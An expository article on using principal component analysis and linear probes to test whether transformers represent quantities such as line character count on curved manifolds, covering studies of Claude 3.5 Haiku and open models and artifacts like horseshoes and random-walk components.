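# Principal component analysis and linear probes as tests for curved representations in transformers

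## Activations, scalar quantities and curves

Principal component analysis (PCA) and linear probes are two statistical methods for studying the internal state of a neural network. PCA finds the orthogonal directions along which a set of vectors varies most. A linear probe is a linear regression or classifier trained to predict some quantity from the vectors. Both methods are standard in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations a trained network carries out.

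A scalar quantity is anything that one number measures, such as a year, an integer, or the number of characters in a line of text. Researchers who apply PCA and linear probes to language models often find that the vectors for such a quantity follow a curve through several dimensions instead of a straight line. Whether these methods can establish that the curve exists, and that the model's computation depends on it, is harder to determine than the plots suggest.

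### Tokens and the residual stream

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, line breaks) and replaces each token with an integer from a fixed list. The integer carries no information about the token's spelling or length. Most current language models are transformers, which turn each integer into a vector, the token's embedding, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms the vector at each token separately.

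Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this architecture in terms of the residual stream: the vector that the model keeps for each token, to which every layer adds its output. After L layers, the residual stream at one token is

x = e + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_L + m_L)

where e is the embedding, and a and m are the outputs of the attention part and the MLP in each layer. The stream does no processing of its own. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

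An activation is the value of this vector for one token at one layer. It is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A million tokens give a cloud of a million points at each layer, and PCA and probes are ways of looking for structure in that cloud.

The individual coordinates of an activation have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, and rotating every matrix that interacts with it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions and subspaces rather than a coordinate that holds the character count.

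Although the residual stream is a sum, each term depends on the earlier terms through non-linear functions, as *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains. If a researcher adds a vector v to the stream at layer 5, the stream at layer 20 does not shift by exactly v, because every layer in between now produces a different output. Determining how the addition affects the model's behaviour requires an experiment.

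### Text wrapped at a fixed width

Source code, email archives and court rulings often break their lines at a fixed width, so a model trained to predict their next token has to predict the line breaks too. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They removed the newlines from ordinary prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5, always breaking after the last word that fits. At width 40, the first line of the Gettysburg Address is "Four score and seven years ago our", which has 34 characters. Adding a space and "fathers" would bring it to 42.

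The quantity of interest is the line character count, the number of characters since the last newline, including those of the current token. At "score" in the line above it is 10, and at "our" it is 34. The 2026 archival version of *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* gives two prompts that show why the count matters for predicting the next token. Both have a limit of 50 characters per line, and in both the last line has reached 42 with the words "also called". In one prompt the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to 46. In the other it is "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51, so the correct next token is a newline.

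To place a newline correctly, the model has to count the characters so far, subtract the count from the line width, and compare the remainder with the length of the next word, which it has not yet produced. The text does not include the width, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines. The first line of the prompts has 49 characters, and adding the next word, "the", would have made 53, so the limit could be anywhere from 49 to 52. That range is too wide to determine whether "aluminum" fits, but further lines narrow it. Gurnee and colleagues do not determine how close the model comes to the best possible inference from these lines, but by the third line it places newlines correctly with high probability at every width they tried.

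The task suits research because the count is easier to label than most quantities in natural text. Researchers know the exact count for every token and can vary it with a short program.

### Three ways to store a count

The residual stream must represent each count from 1 to 150 with a different vector, alongside everything else in the activation. The simplest arrangement spaces the 150 vectors evenly along one direction. The opposite extreme gives each count its own direction, orthogonal to all the others. Between these extremes, the vectors can lie on a curve in a handful of dimensions, with neighbouring counts close together, distant counts far apart, and all the vectors about the same length.

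Activations are noisy, so later layers can distinguish 41 from 42 only if the two vectors differ by more than the noise. If the counts are evenly spaced along a straight line, 149 gaps of that size make the vectors at the far end very long. Gurnee and colleagues argue that transformers handle such a large range poorly, and normalisation makes the problem worse. Before a layer uses an activation, the model rescales it to a standard length, which leaves only its direction. A straight line spans at most 180 degrees as seen from the origin, so neighbouring counts differ in direction by at most about 1.2 degrees on average.

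With 150 orthogonal directions the resolution is excellent, but one quantity takes up 150 dimensions, and the model also has to represent the line width, the characters remaining and the rest of what it extracts from the text. The encoding also loses the order of the numbers. The vector for 42 is as far from the vector for 43 as from the vector for 142, so a small error in the count moves the vector as far as a large one.

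Some arithmetic shows what a curve buys. Suppose that no vector may be longer than 1.

| Arrangement of 150 counts | Dimensions | Distance between neighbours | Distance between counts 30 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.013 | 0.40 |
| One circle | 2 | 0.042 | 1.18 |
| Two circles, one turn and five turns | 4 | 0.151 | 0.83 |
| Orthogonal directions | 150 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

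In the four-dimensional arrangement, the counts go round a circle once in one pair of dimensions and five times in the other, and each pair contributes half of the squared length. The fast circle separates neighbouring counts, but on its own it would put 1, 31 and 61 at the same point. The slow circle prevents that. The two extra dimensions more than triple the distance between neighbours without making the vectors longer. Closed circles put 150 next to 1, which suits weekdays but not character counts, so a count needs an open curve. Gurnee and colleagues report an open, winding curve of this general kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

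Besides improving resolution, curvature lets a layer single out intermediate counts. A layer begins by taking weighted sums of an activation's coordinates. If the counts lie on a straight line, every such sum is the count times a constant, plus another constant, so no choice of weights gives a number that is high for counts near 40 and low on both sides. If they lie on a circle, a weighted sum can have one broad peak at any chosen count, and further dimensions can make the peak narrower. More generally, for a quantity z between 0 and 1, *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) constructs a curve of fixed-length vectors in p + 2 dimensions, from which weighted sums can produce any polynomial in z up to degree p.

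Curves also make it easier to compare two quantities. If count and line width both lie on straight lines, their product grows with each and has no peak where they match. If both lie on circles, at angles θ and φ, the dot product of their vectors is proportional to cos(θ − φ), which is largest when the angles are equal. Rotating one circle by a fixed amount moves the peak, for example to where five characters are left. A curve would therefore be useful to a model, but this is not evidence that any model has one.

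### Intrinsic and embedding dimension

A feature manifold is the curve or surface that activations trace as the represented quantity varies. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021), a review of recordings from animal brains, defines two measures of a manifold's dimensionality. The intrinsic dimension is the number of continuous variables needed to locate a point on the manifold. The embedding dimension is the number of dimensions the manifold occupies in the surrounding space.

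A circle consists of the points (r cos t, r sin t). Its intrinsic dimension is one because a single number, t, fixes the position of a point, and its embedding dimension is two because the circle lies in a plane. A helix, the shape of a coil spring, consists of the points (r cos t, r sin t, bt). Its intrinsic dimension is also one, but its embedding dimension is three because no plane contains the whole curve. A twisted ring can occupy many more dimensions. A character count is one number, so its intrinsic dimension is one, but researchers have to find out its embedding dimension.

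With real data, that figure depends partly on convention. It is usually the number of principal components needed to reach a chosen share of the total variance. Jazayeri and Ostojic give 80% as a common threshold, and a higher threshold generally gives a higher number. They add that most methods seem to overestimate both dimensions when the data are noisy. But in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah warns against treating everything beyond the first few clean components as noise, since the small remainder may be essential to the distances between points.

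### The linear representation hypothesis

Curves of this kind bear on an idea that underlies much of interpretability. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, stated it in the form that made it popular. A feature is, loosely, some property of the input, and each feature has a direction in activation space. An activation is then a weighted sum of those directions:

x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

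where w is a feature's direction and f is how strongly the feature is present. There can be more features than dimensions if the directions are almost orthogonal and few features are active at once, an arrangement that the paper calls superposition. On this one-direction form of the linear representation hypothesis, the character count would have a single direction and the count would set the distance along it.

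Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, noticed that the hypothesis makes two claims at once: that every representation lies along a line, and that an activation is a sparse sum of representations. They dispute only the claim about lines. In their multidimensional version,

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

each f is a short list of numbers, and each V is a matrix that places the list in a small subspace of its own, almost orthogonal to the other subspaces. If every list has just one entry, the older formula comes back.

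A curve for the character count contradicts the one-direction form but is compatible with the multidimensional one. In the same *Circuits Updates*, Olah thinks this contradiction matters little, because a curve can still meet the two conditions he cares about, which are that features combine by addition and that a stronger feature is a longer vector. If activations were not sums at all, the field would have to rethink much of its method.

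A count represented by an angle t on a circle still fits the one-direction form if cos t and sin t are treated as two features, each with its own direction. Elhage and colleagues themselves say that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. Engels and colleagues rule out this split by defining a multidimensional feature as irreducible if no rotation or shift separates it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. The cosine and sine of one angle are not independent, since either determines the other up to its sign. This reply seems right, but it means that whether the circle counts against the one-direction form depends on a definition as well as on measurements.

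Papers in this literature use the word "weak" in different senses. In Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, the strong hypothesis holds that all features a network uses are directions, and the weak one that some are. Finding a curve that a model uses therefore refutes the strong hypothesis but not the weak one, however many are found. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) calls its own hypothesis weak because it admits multidimensional and non-linear parts.

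### Decodable, curved, used

Discussions of these curves often conflate three claims. A quantity is decodable if a trained probe can recover it from the activations. Its representation is curved if the activations trace a manifold of some stated shape. The model uses the curve if its later computation depends on that structure for the behaviour in question.

Decoding a quantity t from activations, identifying the curve they form and showing that the model uses that curve are separate findings. If the activations form a helix, for example, position along the axis increases steadily with t, so a linear regression can read t from the axis alone, and its success gives no information about the coils. Later layers might depend on the axis, the coils, both or neither, and the helix would have the same shape in every case.

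Lee and colleagues define two of the claims precisely. The first, representation formation, holds if Wx + b predicts the quantity for some matrix W and offset b, with an average error below a stated tolerance. The second, representation use, holds if a specified change to the activation produces the corresponding change in the model's output. They want anyone making such a claim to name the model, layer, feature and dataset, because a result for one combination may not hold for another. Their scheme does not cover the shape of a representation, which needs separate evidence.

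A linear probe can fail to recover information that the activations contain. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats linear storage and linear access as separate assumptions, and derives a gap between what linear and non-linear decoding can recover. The opposite error is to conclude from a probe's success that the system itself decodes the information linearly. In neuroscience, Jazayeri and Ostojic see no reason to assume in advance that a brain relies on the linear decoders that experimenters apply to it.

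To test whether a quantity can be decoded, researchers evaluate a probe on activations held out from training and check what other information it could be using. To test the shape of the representation, they run PCA on the average activation for each value, measure how similar those averages are to one another, or train probes to output the sine and cosine of the quantity. They also need to know which curves PCA would produce from any smoothly varying sequence.

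Evidence that a model uses a curve has to involve the model's own computation. Researchers can ablate a direction or subspace and measure how much worse the model performs. In activation patching, they replace all or part of an activation with its value from another input and observe the output. The weights of an attention head show which directions it can compare. Steering adds vectors that push an activation along the curve. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) uses steering to distinguish a manifold that the model uses from one that is merely present. Researchers can also train a model towards a given curve and observe how its behaviour changes. All these findings are specific to a task, so a curve that governs line breaks might play no part when a user asks the same model how long a line is.

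## Principal component analysis of averaged activations

The activation for a token 42 characters into a line reflects the word itself, the topic of the text and much else besides the character count, which may account for only a small part of the variance across activations. To isolate the count, researchers average the activations of many tokens at each count, which cancels most of the other differences, and then run PCA on the averages.

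### From labelled tokens to a plot

Suppose that a quantity takes K different values. A researcher labels each token with its value, runs the model on the text and records the activation x of every token at one layer. If n tokens share the value v, their per-value mean is

μ(v) = (1/n) Σ x

where the sum runs over those n tokens. The researcher then centres the K means by subtracting their own average, m, which leaves only the differences between values. The covariance matrix of the centred means is

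C = (1/K) Σ (μ(v) − m)(μ(v) − m)ᵀ

where the sum runs over the values. The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, which are the directions u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on that satisfy

C uₖ = λₖ uₖ

The number λₖ is the variance of the means along uₖ, so the fraction of variance explained by that component is λₖ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …). Each mean μ(v) has the coordinate uₖ · (μ(v) − m) along uₖ. Researchers plot the first two or three coordinates, usually with a colour scale for v.

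Some properties of these plots follow from the algebra alone. K centred means span at most K − 1 dimensions, so a quantity with six values needs at most five components. If u is an eigenvector, so is −u, so a plot and its mirror image are equally correct. Each mean has equal weight, so a value with 50 tokens influences the components as much as one with 50,000.

An average over n activations contains noise with 1/n of the variance of single activations, so rare values can distort the result. If the variance of activations within each value is 50 times the variance of the true means, averages over 100 tokens contain noise with half the variance of the true means. *An Exploration of Pathologies of Multilevel Principal Components Analysis in Statistical Models*, a paper on the statistics of face shape, demonstrates the problem with small groups. PCA of the group means suggested strong differences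 where none existed, and these false differences shrank as the groups grew.

### Twelve points on a circle

If the means for a quantity with twelve values are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, at (cos t, sin t) for t = 0°, 30°, 60° and so on, their average is the origin. The twelve values of cos² t add up to 6, as do those of sin² t, so the variance along each axis is 6/12 = 0.5. The products cos t sin t add up to zero, so C has 0.5 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere. The two eigenvalues are therefore equal, so each component explains 50% of the variance, and any pair of perpendicular axes in the plane could serve as the principal components.

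Now let the same twelve means also go twice round a circle of radius 0.5 in two further dimensions:

(cos t, sin t, 0.5 cos 2t, 0.5 sin 2t)

The added pair is a second harmonic, a wave that completes two cycles while the original completes one. The four variances are 0.5, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.125, for a total of 1.25, so the components explain 40%, 40%, 10% and 10% of the variance. Although the intrinsic dimension is one, a researcher will count two components with a threshold of 80% of the variance, three with 90%, and four with 95%.

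The number of components can therefore be much larger than the intrinsic dimension. When the data are per-value means, an intrinsic dimension of one is not a finding, because the researcher grouped the tokens by a single number and the means form a sequence with one index whatever the model does. The plot can still show whether that sequence is smooth, with neighbouring values close together, and how it bends.

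Researchers estimate the intrinsic dimension of unaveraged activations from data, using tools other than PCA. In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca (2026) compared PCA with TwoNN on the outputs of attention heads in vision transformers for 80,000 images. TwoNN estimates dimension from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. The number of components needed for 99% of the variance rose steadily from the first layer to the last, whereas the TwoNN estimate rose and then fell. Maiorca interprets the widening gap as a sign that the outputs lie on more strongly curved manifolds in later layers.

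### Variance and importance

The second harmonic, which is the small circle in the example, supports Olah's warning against dismissing small components. It has only 20% of the variance but accounts for 48% of the squared distance between neighbouring values. Neighbouring points are 0.52 apart on the large circle alone and 0.72 apart when the small circle is included. The small circle adds nothing to the distance between opposite points. A plot of the first two components would show only the large circle, which has 80% of the variance.

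A trained network can have the same mismatch between variance and function. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify two independent features of its input. The easy feature was a linear function of the input, and the hard one was highly non-linear. The network classified both perfectly on new data. It read both answers linearly from its last hidden layer, where the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. The top principal components separated the inputs clearly by the easy feature and hardly at all by the hard one. The order of learning partly explains this gap, which narrowed when the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first.

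Averaging by value partly protects against this bias. If the easy feature is equally common at every value of the hard one, it cancels out of the means, leaving only the hard feature for PCA to find. The bias is still a problem for the small components of a curve. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give an example from GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters. When they patched approximations of a number's activation into the model, it added more accurately with a fitted curve of nine terms than with the first nine principal components, although no other nine directions capture as much variance as those components.

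### The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues applied the procedure to their wrapped prose, averaging the residual stream after layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150 and running PCA on the 150 means. The first six of the 149 possible components explain 95% of the variance. The means form a twisting curve that resembles a helix when plotted on components 1 to 3, and a more complicated twist on components 4 to 6.

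Gurnee and colleagues also found a similar curve using a sparse dictionary for the model, a large set of directions learned without labels, only a few of which are active on any token. Ten of the dictionary's features respond to particular ranges of the character count. When the researchers rebuilt each activation from those ten features and averaged again, the new curve closely followed the original, with slight kinks near the features' own directions. The two methods are not fully independent, because the researchers used the labels to pick out the ten features.

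The dictionary also helped Gurnee and colleagues choose the labels. Computing per-value means requires knowing in advance which quantity to label, and they report that their first attempts, with probes and patching alone, went badly. They did not know they had to distinguish the character count from the line width, and they did not expect the model to represent the width only on newline tokens. Some of their early probes targeted a mixture of the two quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. They expect the approach to work for known continuous variables but to become difficult for concepts that are hard to express as a number.

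A smooth curve does not prove that the activations were averaged by the right label. The number of tokens since the last newline rises with the number of characters, so averages by token number would probably also form a smooth curve, though a more blurred one. Averaging also cancels only variation unrelated to the label. In the wrapped prose, a character count of 10 occurs at every line width, but a count of 148 occurs only at width 150, so the means for high counts could include information about wide lines. This effect should be small if the model represents width only on newline tokens, but it may not be zero, since Gurnee and colleagues found a few count features that respond more strongly at some widths than at others.

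The character count may also share some of its six components with other features. PCA on the means cannot reveal these features because averaging has already removed them. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this general problem but consider it less serious here, because the count is present on almost every token and superposition works best for features that are rarely active. Their argument is plausible for this one subspace in wrapped text, but it does not apply to quantities that appear only occasionally.

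The curves for other quantities in the same task have different dimensions. For the number of characters remaining, which Gurnee and colleagues studied up to 40, two components explain 92% of the variance. They attribute the smaller number of components to the smaller range. Token length fits that explanation less well. It ranges only from 1 to 14, but when the model's embedding vectors are averaged for each length, three components explain only 70% of the variance. In those three components, the averages form a circle with an additional oscillation.

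### Seven open models

*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) repeated the analysis on open-weight models. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters per line and, for each model, averaged the activations at the layer where a linear probe predicted the count best.

| Model | Layer | Variance in components 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 98.2% |
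| Pythia-410m | 6 | 97.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 95.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 93.9% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 78.8% |

In most of these models, the curve fits in fewer principal components than in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In Llama-3.1-8B, components 4 to 6 raise the total explained variance only from 97.1% to 98.0%, and the cleanest helix usually appears in the first three components. Gemma-2-9B gains more from a fourth component, which brings its total to 97.6%. The comparison with Haiku is rough because the studies used different layers and line widths as well as different models.

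A model can have a high percentage of its variance in three components and still do the task poorly. Pythia-160m has a slightly higher percentage than Gemma-2-9B, but it predicts only 36.1% of newlines correctly, compared with 77.9% for Gemma-2-9B. Models in the GPT-2 family predict between 12.3% and 19.7% of newlines correctly, and GPT-2's mean activations follow a less coherent path.

Every line in this study has the same width, so the characters so far and the characters remaining always add up to 150. The mean activations for one quantity are therefore those for the other in reverse order, and PCA cannot show which quantity the model represents. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by using many line widths.

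### The range of values

On the study's web page, T-Tech also reports how the means rotate in the plane of components 1 and 2. In Llama-3.1-8B, 99.2% of the steps from one count to the next turn in the same direction, compared with 80.0% in Gemma-2-9B and 57.7% in GPT-2. Steps in random directions would give about 50%. The rotation is clockwise in some models and anticlockwise in others. This is more likely an accident of the calculation than a difference between the models, since reversing the sign of either component reverses the rotation, but T-Tech treats it as a difference between the models.

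A straight line fitted to the angle gives one full turn every 154.7 characters in Llama-3.1-8B, 154.2 in Qwen3-8B and 155.1 in Gemma-2-9B. These periods are close to the line width, but they are weak evidence that the models have such a period or tune the curve to the width, because the angle also depends on the range of counts that the researchers included. PCA measures positions from the average of the means, which is not the circle's centre when the means cover only part of a circle. Half a circle spans 180° from its true centre and about 245° from the average of its own points. PCA also bends many other smooth sequences into an arc that covers most of a turn.

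A narrow range can also make a curve look straight. If the twelve points from the earlier example cover only a quarter of the circle, about 95% of their variance falls on one component. A researcher who looked only at that quarter could reasonably conclude that the model represents the quantity along a line.

When PCA is applied to a wide range of inputs, a difference between two parts of the range can dominate the first component. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on the integers from 0 to 360, each a single token for that model, and applied PCA to the residual stream after its first layer. The first component jumps sharply at 100. They infer that the model represents three-digit numbers differently from shorter ones. When they repeated the analysis on only 0 to 99, the first component rose roughly linearly with the number. Both plots describe their data accurately, and neither range is the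 natural one. They used the smaller range for their study of addition because the numbers to be added were all below 100.

### Brackets, indentation, tables and numbers

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) studied other ordered quantities in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B to find out whether Haiku's curve is typical. They counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance among the per-value mean activations. Numeric magnitude here is the exponent of the largest power of ten that does not exceed the number, so it is 0 for 7, 1 for 70 and 2 for 700.

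| Quantity | Values | Maximum possible components | Components for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket nesting depth | 0 to 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Table column | 0 to 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Python indentation level | 0 to 5 | 5 | 2 to 3 |
| Table row | 0 to 14 | 14 | 1 to 4 |
| Numeric magnitude | 0 to 8 | 8 | 4 to 5 |

Bassi and Tomar say that their results for bracket depth and table column replicate the curved one-dimensional manifold in Haiku. They seem to confuse two meanings of "one-dimensional". Haiku's curve has an intrinsic dimension of one, but it takes six principal components to capture 95% of its variance. Averaged activations with over 90% of their variance on a single component lie near a straight line, or at most on a gentle arc, so the result is closer to a counterexample than to a replication.

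For bracket depth, it is doubtful that the means form even a line. Bassi and Tomar also plotted the similarity between the means at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B. The mean for depth 0 points in a distinct direction, while the means for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction. A single outlier is enough to produce a dominant first component. If ten means were identical and the eleventh differed, one component would explain 100% of the variance. The model might therefore represent little more than whether a token is inside brackets. A researcher can check for this by removing the outlying mean and running PCA again on the rest.

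An outlier may also explain why the first component's share of the variance for indentation and table rows jumps to nearly 100% in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B. The means may actually lie close to a line there, but a single mean much longer than the others would cause the same jump.

Numeric magnitude is at the other extreme, with a first component that explains only 40% to 62% of the variance and means that follow no clear order in the plots. This does not contradict the break at 100 in GPT-J, because that result concerns single-token integers and a nine-digit number normally takes several tokens. Very large numbers are also rare in web text. If the sample contained few of them, noise in their means would have increased the number of components needed to explain the variance.

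Bassi and Tomar suggest that a quantity needs few components if the model can determine it from the current token, and more if the model has to combine information from several positions or interpret the text. They call this classification tentative. Bracket depth fits it poorly, since the same bracket can occur at any depth.

### What the averages leave out

All these percentages describe the variance between values. If every value has the same number of tokens, the total variance of the activations splits exactly into two parts:

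total variance = variance of the per-value means + average variance within values

PCA on the means leaves out the scatter among activations that share a value. If the means account for 2% of the total variance, a curve that explains 95% of the variance of the means explains 1.9% of the variance of the activations. For comparison, *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) applies PCA to unaveraged activations from all tokens and layers, each scaled to the same length, as several models process prompts that contain worked examples. Thirty components explain between 40% and 90% of the variance, depending on the model.

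Scatter matters more when single activations do not form a compact cloud around each mean. For example, activations for a count of 40 might form one cluster in prose and another in source code. Their mean would then lie between the clusters, where there may be no activations at all. Bassi and Tomar point out that their results are compatible with such cases. They write that a dominant first component among the means is necessary but not sufficient for single tokens to lie near a line.

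Gemma-3-4B has the most compact set of means among the seven open models, but a linear probe reads the count less accurately from its single activations than from those of any other model except GPT-2. The single activations may scatter widely around the curve, or the curve may bend in a way that a linear probe cannot fit. The PCA percentages are compatible with both explanations.

The best check on a structure found in averaged activations is to apply it to single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues did this about 90% of the way through Claude 3.5 Haiku's layers. They averaged the activations for each number of characters remaining in the line and for each length of the next token, and PCA placed the two sets of means in perpendicular subspaces. In three dimensions, a flat plane separates the combinations in which the next token fits from those in which it does not. The same plane also separated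 individual tokens well, ranking a token that should precede a newline above one that should not in 91% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the errors arise because the model does not always predict the next word correctly.

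## Curves that principal component analysis produces from any smooth sequence

Much of the shape in a PCA plot of per-value means can arise just because neighbouring values have similar vectors. If the similarity between two means depends only on how far apart their values are, the principal components are sine waves or close to them, whatever the network computes.

### Similarity that depends only on distance

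The calculation is easiest with a table G of dot products between the centred means:

G(v, w) = (μ(v) − m) · (μ(w) − m)

G has one row and one column for each of the K values. Its non-zero eigenvalues are K times those of the covariance matrix C. If g is an eigenvector of G with length 1 and eigenvalue κ, the plotted coordinate of value v on the corresponding principal component is √κ g(v).

Suppose that the K values form a ring, as the months do, and that G(v, w) = f(d), where d is the number of steps from v to w. Each row of G is then the row above it shifted by one place, which makes G a circulant matrix. Now multiply G by the wave cos(2πkw/K), which completes k cycles round the ring. Row v of the result is

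Σ f(d) cos(2πk(v + d)/K)

where the sum runs over all steps d round the ring. Steps of d and −d have the same f, and cos(a + b) + cos(a − b) = 2 cos a cos b, so the sum equals

F(k) cos(2πkv/K), with F(k) = Σ f(d) cos(2πkd/K)

This is the original wave multiplied by F(k), so the wave is an eigenvector with eigenvalue F(k). The sine wave with k cycles is another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, and plotting the two waves against each other gives a circle.

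The argument works for every f. The choice of f affects only its Fourier coefficients F(k), which determine the variance of each pair of waves. If f changes gradually with distance, F(k) is large for slow waves and small for fast ones, so the slowest waves become the top components. If every value had its own orthogonal direction, F(k) would be the same for every wave, and PCA would not rank any wave above another. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives the same connection between PCA and the Fourier transform for physical systems on a regular grid.

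Neuroscientists have seen these waves in PCA of brain recordings. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn showed that PCA produces oscillating components from signals that are smooth in time or space, and from brief signals that are shifted relative to one another. In a commentary on Shinn's paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording add that very different datasets can share nearly the same components, so it is hard to tell what the components mean or where they come from.

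The appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows how shifts in timing alone create extra components. If many neurons' activity follows the same bell-shaped curve z(t), their joint activity occupies one dimension. If neuron i instead responds slightly early or late, by τᵢ, its activity is approximately z(t) + τᵢ z′(t), so the slope z′(t) appears as a second component, and further terms of the Taylor expansion add more. The first few components look like waves of increasing frequency, although no neuron oscillates. Similarly, each of the ten count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku is active over its own range of counts. PCA would turn such a family of shifted bumps into waves whether or not the model uses them.

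### Horseshoes and Lissajous curves

Character counts and years have a first and a last value, so the rows of G do not wrap round and the derivation for a ring no longer holds exactly. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, solved a case with ends, in which similarity falls exponentially with distance. For positions x and y between 0 and 1, the similarity is e^(−|x − y|). After centring, the eigenvectors are approximately

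sin(a(x − ½)) and cos(a(x − ½)) − c

where c is a constant that makes the average zero, and the eigenvalues are 1/(1 + a²). The ends permit only certain values of a. The lowest is 3.67, which gives a little more than half a wave across the range, and the next is 6.39, which gives slightly more than one full wave. The first component therefore runs from one extreme to the other while the second rises and falls once. Plotted against each other, they form a horseshoe.

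Diaconis and his colleagues wanted to explain a plot of votes in the US House of Representatives in 2005. They measured the distance between each pair of 401 members by how often the two disagreed over 669 roll calls, then transformed the distances so that large ones counted for less. They applied multidimensional scaling, which reconstructs positions from a table of distances and amounts to PCA when the distances are Euclidean. The plot showed two horseshoes, one for each party, and PCA on the votes themselves gave a similar picture. The order of the members along the horseshoes mostly agreed with an advocacy group's ratings of how liberal they were, so the plot contained information about politics even though the bend did not represent a second political dimension.

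An ordered sequence does not bend if its means are evenly spaced along a straight line, because all their variance is then on one component. A bend appears when distances saturate, meaning that they stop growing in proportion to the difference between the values. *Horseshoes in multi-dimensional scaling*, a demonstration from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, recovers a set of points faithfully from their distances, then caps the large distances and gets a horseshoe from the same points. Distances between activations of equal length also saturate, because two vectors of length 1 are 1.41 apart when orthogonal and can never be more than 2 apart.

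De Leeuw's follow-up, *A Horseshoe for Multidimensional Scaling*, also finds horseshoes without the exponential formula, for other similarity matrices that depend only on distance and are totally positive (a technical condition on the signs of their sub-determinants). Diaconis and colleagues explain that, by standard theory, such matrices have one eigenvector that only rises and another that rises and then falls, and that any two vectors with those shapes trace a horseshoe.

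Plots of pairs of later components show Lissajous curves with more bends and crossings than a horseshoe. A Lissajous curve is the path of a point whose horizontal and vertical coordinates each oscillate at a fixed frequency. A horseshoe is a simple example in which one coordinate oscillates about twice as fast as the other.

### A random walk as the null case

A random walk offers a comparison with almost no structure. Each position is the previous position plus a random vector that is independent of all earlier ones. In a space with many more dimensions than steps, these random vectors are nearly orthogonal, so each step of the walk goes in a new direction. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved what PCA makes of it. For a long walk of n steps, the coordinate of step t on component k is proportional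 to

(1/k) cos(πkt/n)

and component k explains a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. Because cos 2θ = 2 cos² θ − 1, the first two components trace a parabola. The formulas closely matched a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied plots of a network's weights during training, in which other researchers had noticed that two components hold most of the variance. They found that the weights of an image classifier have component variances like those of a random walk with drift. *the purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to activations followed from layer to layer. If the path looks like a random walk, the researcher has found no pattern in how the layers process the data.

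The walk spreads over as many dimensions as it has steps, but its first component explains 61% of the variance and its first six explain 91%. The table compares these figures with those for character counts, and the open models' figures come from T-Tech. The second row comes from Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's formula for a walk with momentum, using 150 positions. Each step in this walk is 70% of the previous step plus a new random vector.

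| Sequence | Components 1 to 3 | Components 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 83% | 91% |
| Random walk with 70% momentum | 87% | 95% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, after layer 2 | – | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 5 | 97.1% | 98.0% |
| GPT-2, layer 6 | 78.8% | 81.7% |

Haiku's 95% in six components is only slightly above the figure for a random walk with independent steps, which needs twelve components to reach 95%. A moderate correlation between successive steps is enough to produce the difference, so high explained variance in six components is weak evidence that the model has organised the counts in a special way. It isn't evidence against such organisation either, because a curve that the model depends on could have the same percentages. A stronger correlation between steps would also produce Llama's 97.1% in three components. The variance of GPT-2's means is less concentrated in the first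 few components than a random walk's, perhaps because noise in the averages spreads it over all the components.

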